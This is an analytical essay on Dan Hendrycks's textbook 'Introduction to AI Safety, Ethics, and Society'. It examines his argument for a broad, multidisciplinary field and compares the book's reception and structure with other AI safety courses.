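A book that grew out of a course on machine learning doesn't obviously need chapters on treaties, bargaining and moral philosophy. Hendrycks has not set out his reasons for adding them as one formal argument, but his papers and the textbook's introduction contain one. It has four steps:

1. Competition and badly run organisations cause much of the danger from AI.
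2. Making each AI system safe doesn't guarantee a safe outcome when many systems and developers interact.
3. Established ideas from other disciplines, such as engineering and economics, apply to AI.
4. People outside machine learning therefore need to learn about the problem too.

### Competition and the Boeing 737 MAX

The first step predates the course. It appeared in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, where Hendrycks and his co-authors supported it with the case of the Boeing 737 MAX. By their account, Boeing made unsafe design choices to keep pace with its competitors and put pressure on inspectors. Two of the aircraft then crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Hendrycks and his co-authors expected AI companies to face the same temptation, because competitors often care more about low costs and an early release than about safety. They also doubted that regulators would always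 resist pressure, since companies lobby them and governments fear falling behind other countries.

In 2021, however, they concluded from this that the field needed more technical researchers. A larger research community could make safe systems cheaper to build, which would relieve the pressure to cut corners. If a safeguard costs a company $10 million, and leaving it out costs an average of $6 million in fines and lost customers, the company will leave it out. Research that cut the safeguard's cost to $5 million would change that decision, and so would a law that raised the average penalty to $11 million. Competition is therefore as much a reason to study regulation as to do technical research.

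Hendrycks and Mazeika went further in 2022. They counted competitive pressure among many indirect causes of accidents, along with what a research field rewards and how wise its leaders are. They also sorted the risks into three levels, an idea they took partly from a US Defense Department review. System risks concern whether a single AI works safely. Operational risks concern the organisation that runs it, which might let somebody steal the model. Institutional and societal risks include arms races. These levels match the textbook's later chapters better than the four pillars do: single-agent safety covers the first, safety engineering the second, and collective action and governance the third. (Hendrycks and Mazeika also suggested dividing most safety research into AI security, transparency and machine ethics, so they didn't think of the pillars as the only sensible division.)

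Boeing knew how to build safe airliners, and pressure led it away from good practice. But nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, so an AI company under no pressure could still fail. People who think this is the main danger have reason to fear that broadening the field will dilute work on misaligned goals. The engineer zeshen came close to this position in 2022, calling such goals "the hard problem".

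One reply is that Hendrycks hasn't given up the technical work. According to *Research Projects*, his organisation, the Center for AI Safety, is trying to solve "the technical challenge at the heart of AI safety" and also pursues multidisciplinary research. Another reply is that the new subjects mostly attract new people. A political scientist who studies bargaining between AI developers probably wouldn't have trained neural networks instead. But funders have limited budgets, and a student who could do either kind of work might read the textbook and choose policy. Whether breadth dilutes technical research depends on how many people and how much money would otherwise have gone to it, and Hendrycks gives no figures for either.

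Critics of AI safety make the opposite complaint, that research on existential risk takes talent, money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the "distraction argument" in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Both complaints are strongest if the supply of attention is fixed. If a broader field brings in people who would otherwise have ignored AI, neither group has to lose anything.

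### Safe systems and unsafe outcomes

Hendrycks and his co-authors had also made a version of the second step in 2021, when they wrote that even reliable AI systems would not ensure safety if the institutions steering them made poor decisions. Hendrycks organises *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* around this idea. After the chapters on making AI systems safe, he asks how people should direct them, and then how to coordinate many systems, developers and countries with competing interests.

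"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) illustrates poor robustness with the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market movements and set off a feedback loop. Within minutes, they had wiped a trillion dollars off the value of shares.

Similar crashes can happen even if every program follows a sensible rule. Suppose a trading program limits its losses by selling its shares once the price has fallen by 2%, and its sale lowers the price by another 0.1 percentage points. A developer who tested this program alone would find nothing wrong with it, because it only turns a 2% fall into a 2.1% fall. But a hundred such programs would turn it into a 12% fall.

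One objection is that the developer's test was too narrow. A truly safe trading program would be safe in a market full of similar programs, which the developer could have simulated. On this view, the second step is true only for a weak meaning of "safe", and better tests of individual systems would solve the problem.

Better tests would help, but a developer can't test a program against others that rivals keep secret or haven't written yet. Even a developer who foresaw the crash could do little alone, because if one of the hundred programs kept its shares, the price would fall by 11.9% instead of 12%. Somebody has to make a rule for the whole market, such as a pause in trading when prices fall too fast. The second step is therefore the best supported of the four. That step matters less if one developer gets so far ahead that the outcome depends mainly on its own system.

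### Frameworks from other disciplines

Hendrycks thinks most people approach AI risk with "largely implicit conceptual models", which shape their conclusions without their noticing. He wants to replace these with explicit models that have held up over time. He chose models general enough to apply to individuals, companies, states and AI systems, so that readers can keep using them as the technology changes. Hendrycks and Mazeika had made the same case for safety engineering, whose concepts dozens of industries have used.

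They illustrated these concepts with anomaly detection. A detector can reveal new hazards and reduce operators' exposure to them. It adds a layer of defence and can trigger a fail-safe when a model encounters something unfamiliar. It may also make inspections cheaper. If researchers develop good detectors early, regulators could require them after a crisis, when governments are most ready to act and tend to use whatever ideas are available.

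But none of this predicts how many anomalies a detector will catch, and nearly the same words could describe a useless detector. The paper's testable finding about detectors comes from measurements of image classifiers. More accurate classifiers tend to be better at detecting anomalies, though some methods improve detection without much change in accuracy. Researchers could have found this without any hazard analysis. The best objection to the third step is that general frameworks supply a vocabulary for AI but few claims that an experiment could refute. Roytburg and Miller describe a related complaint about AI ethics, which they call the "scoping argument". Engineers who hear calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" may not know what to change in a model.

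The objection applies to some of the frameworks more than others. The Swiss cheese calculation gives a definite answer once somebody has measured how often safeguards fail together. Game theory also gives predictions, but only if the payoffs are known, and nobody has measured them for AI developers. Other frameworks mainly help people ask better questions, as STPA did when it led analysts to consider a shutdown that comes too late. Such questions are useful even without predictions, and researchers could test how useful by giving the same AI system to several teams, having only some of them use the framework, and comparing the hazards they find.

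In 2021, Hendrycks and his co-authors pointed out that safety methods for electromechanical hardware had not carried over to software, and they expected software safety methods not to carry over to machine learning. A year later, Hendrycks was recommending concepts from older industries, which is in some tension with the earlier view. The two positions are compatible if methods for finding and repairing faults inside a machine don't carry over but methods for managing the organisation around it do. Most of what the textbook borrows from safety engineering concerns managing the organisation.

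Hendrycks and Mazeika credited these concepts with letting industries run dangerous systems "without catastrophes", but a long record of use is weaker evidence than it seems. Aviation had used safety engineering for decades when Boeing built the 737 MAX. Hendrycks could reply that the concepts were sound and Boeing failed because it took shortcuts. That is probably true, but it means that good concepts protect people only if companies have reasons to apply them, which brings the argument back to competition.

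### Teaching people outside machine learning

If companies, armies and governments cause much of the danger, then many of the important decisions belong to managers, officers and officials. The fourth step follows fairly naturally. When the Center for AI Safety launched the textbook in 2024, it called AI safety "a societal challenge" and said that understanding the risks requires several disciplines that no single text had yet combined. Readers need no background in AI or philosophy and can choose which chapters to read. The Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects* similarly describes efforts to make the field easier to enter and to study AI's effects on society from new perspectives.

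The step shows that these people need teaching, but not that one scheme should cover everything they need. The 2021 paper had four areas and an explicit limit on what counted, so a researcher could use it to choose a project. A scheme that also covers treaties, theories of wellbeing and building ventilation is too broad for anyone to use in deciding what to do first.

Hendrycks and Mazeika advised researchers to set priorities by weighing importance, neglectedness and tractability, and by asking what one more person would add. Suppose solving one problem would reduce risk by 10 units and 500 people already work on it, while solving another would reduce risk by 4 units and 20 people work on it. If the next person's contribution is roughly the problem's value divided by the number already working on it, that person would contribute 0.02 units on the first problem or 0.2 on the second, so working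 on the less important problem would reduce risk ten times as much.

This method can lead researchers towards broader subjects. Hendrycks and Mazeika's signs of neglect include that a problem lies outside most researchers' skills and that its harms are spread across society. For ML researchers, many questions of governance and collective action have both features. But these problems may be less tractable for someone without the right training, so the method doesn't favour broader subjects for everyone.

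The Center for AI Safety also has a rule against doing research that makes models safer only by making them more capable in general. The rule excludes some projects but doesn't provide a way to rank the rest.

The objection is therefore fair if the textbook is read as a research agenda, though Hendrycks doesn't present it as one. He writes that he had to choose what to leave out and hopes the book will be "a starting point" from which readers can build their own picture. A textbook also doesn't need to say which problems should be solved first. Still, a researcher who wants a short list of open problems will find the 2021 paper more useful, even though parts of it are out of date.

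### Reviews, endorsements and enrolment

Two years after Hendrycks's textbook came out, there is little independent evidence of what experts think of it. No academic journal seems to have reviewed it. On one reader review page, it averages 3.8 out of five stars from 25 ratings, but these are too few to show much, and the readers may not be specialists.

The publisher printed endorsements from three well-known researchers. Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio praised the book for covering coordination problems as well as technical ones. Boaz Barak of Harvard praised its "unique coverage of both the technical and social aspects of the field" and thought it worth reading even for people who disagree with some of the arguments. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, recommended it to anyone who wants to understand AI risk in full. Publishers print only favourable endorsements, so these aren't independent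 evidence. Krueger was also already interested in a broader field, having co-written a 2020 survey on safety with several stakeholders that Hendrycks and his co-authors cited in 2021.

The center's free online course on the textbook began in July 2024, with nine weeks of small-group discussion followed by a four-week project. Connor Smith, a program manager at the center, reported in *AI Safety & Society Textbook* (Smith, 2025) that the course had taught over 500 students by June 2025. The 2022 summer programme had far fewer graduates, but it took much more time than this course, which needs about five hours a week. Smith didn't report how many students finished the course, and people who sign up for a free introduction may not agree with the way it divides the subject.

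The students' projects suggest that the breadth appeals to people with different interests. *Featured Projects* lists eight from the spring and summer of 2025. Some are technical, such as one on detecting attacks that hijack groups of AI agents. Others cover the centralisation of computing power in China, the role of company insiders in AI safety, and the option of not building AGI. The organisers selected these projects, so they may not be typical.

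Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, announced a free Coursera course, a shortened and updated version of *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. Its three modules cover AI's abilities and the causes of its progress, the major risks, and governance. None is specifically about technical safety research, so the course continues the trend towards treating the pillars as a specialist subject. However, the module on risks may cover some of the same problems, and newcomers who have only a few hours have little use for a research agenda.

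There is less evidence that universities have adopted the book. Smith mentioned lecture slides for teachers but named no university that uses them. For the *AI Safety Atlas*, CeSIA (the French Center for AI Safety) lists courses at UBC Vancouver and ENS Paris, and two run by the training programme ML4Good. This comparison may understate how widely Hendrycks's book is used, since a lecturer can assign a free book without telling anyone.

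Citation counts wouldn't settle the matter even if a reliable one existed for the textbook. Most of its first chapter came out earlier as *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, so scholars who use the four sources of risk can cite that paper instead. Others cite Hendrycks's work to disagree with it, as Kroll and colleagues did with the 2021 paper.

### How other courses divide the field

The *AI Safety Atlas* is the closest match in scope. Grey and colleagues divide the risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and sort the remedies the same way. They knew Hendrycks's classification of risks, but theirs differs from it.

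| Hendrycks's source of risk | Closest place in the Atlas |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Misuse |
| AI race | No category of its own; competition makes all three kinds of risk worse |
| Organisational risks | No category of its own; safety culture is a remedy for systemic risks |
| Rogue AIs | Misalignment |

The Atlas's systemic risks are problems that emerge when AI interacts with other complex systems. This is close to the subject of Hendrycks's chapter on complex systems, but not to the textbook's version of systemic safety, which includes defensive technologies that Grey and colleagues put under misuse. So the shared word "systemic" is not evidence that they took the category from him.

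Treating competition as something that worsens every risk avoids some of the overlap between Hendrycks's categories, but students who read the Atlas may pay less attention to competition as a problem in its own right.

The Atlas also shows that a broad textbook can give misaligned goals a good deal of room, despite the fear that breadth crowds out technical work. Its first four chapters cover capabilities, risks, strategies and governance, and the other five are technical. One of these covers the difficulty of telling an AI what people want, and another explains why an AI might learn a different goal anyway.

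University courses in computer science are mostly narrower. Stanford's course (2024) concentrates on interpretability, robustness and evaluations, with some discussion of social concerns. Princeton's *COS 598A* (2025) is about how to keep AI systems safe and "aligned with the intention of their builder". In Hendrycks's terms, that is a question about control, which leaves open whether the builder's intentions are good. Barak endorsed the textbook, but his course at Harvard (2025) covers a broad list of topics without arranging them by the four pillars.

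Student groups can also draw on other traditions. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the summer reading group at MIT, has separate units on outer alignment (whether the goal people specify is the one they want) and inner alignment (whether the model adopts that goal). It also covers forecasts, threat models and policy. Hendrycks's split between control and the choice of values differs from the split between outer and inner alignment, since a developer could solve both of the latter for a dictator.

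Several of these courses share topics with the pillars, but that is weak evidence of influence. Robustness was already one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, and Roytburg and Miller trace the technical agenda of AI safety back to that paper. A course with monitoring and systemic safety as main headings would be stronger evidence, since that combination is distinctive, but none of these courses is known to have them. Their teachers may still have learned from Hendrycks's work without copying its headings.

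Some teachers designed similarly broad courses in other ways. *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* describes a course that a philosopher planned to teach in autumn 2023, before the textbook came out. The course combined philosophy, AI safety and the social study of science and technology, for students who knew nothing about AI. The philosopher combined these fields because they had trained in all three.

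Part of *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, a graduate course taught by the computer scientist Aaron Roth at the University of Pennsylvania, starts from economics. It includes Harsanyi's work on adding up wellbeing, which Hendrycks also covers, and a unit on institutions and competition. Hendrycks mostly treats competition between developers as a danger, whereas Roth's unit includes "emergent alignment through competition", the idea that rivalry between AI providers might make their systems serve people better.

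AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course*, which follows a curriculum by BlueDot Impact, is for professionals from any field and begins with the race to build AGI. Someone who accepted the first and fourth steps of Hendrycks's argument would likely choose this order, but many people in the field worry about a race without having read him.

Most students will learn about ML safety in a general course on AI, if at all. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025) describes one such course at the University of Texas at Austin, open to undergraduates in every major. The course spends one week on alignment and existential threats, and separate weeks on bias and disinformation. Hendrycks covers all these topics in one book because he thinks they are connected.

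Researchers connect AI safety and AI ethics less often. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by keyword. Only 609, or 9.5%, had terms from both fields. In the network of authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same field. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the figure rose to 91%. Much of the contact between the fields therefore depends on those 400 people.

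The division isn't complete, since about half of the authors in that network had used keywords from both fields, though a single word in one paper could be enough for that. The data show how separate the two fields were when Hendrycks put them in one textbook, but they end too soon after its publication to show whether it has brought the fields closer.
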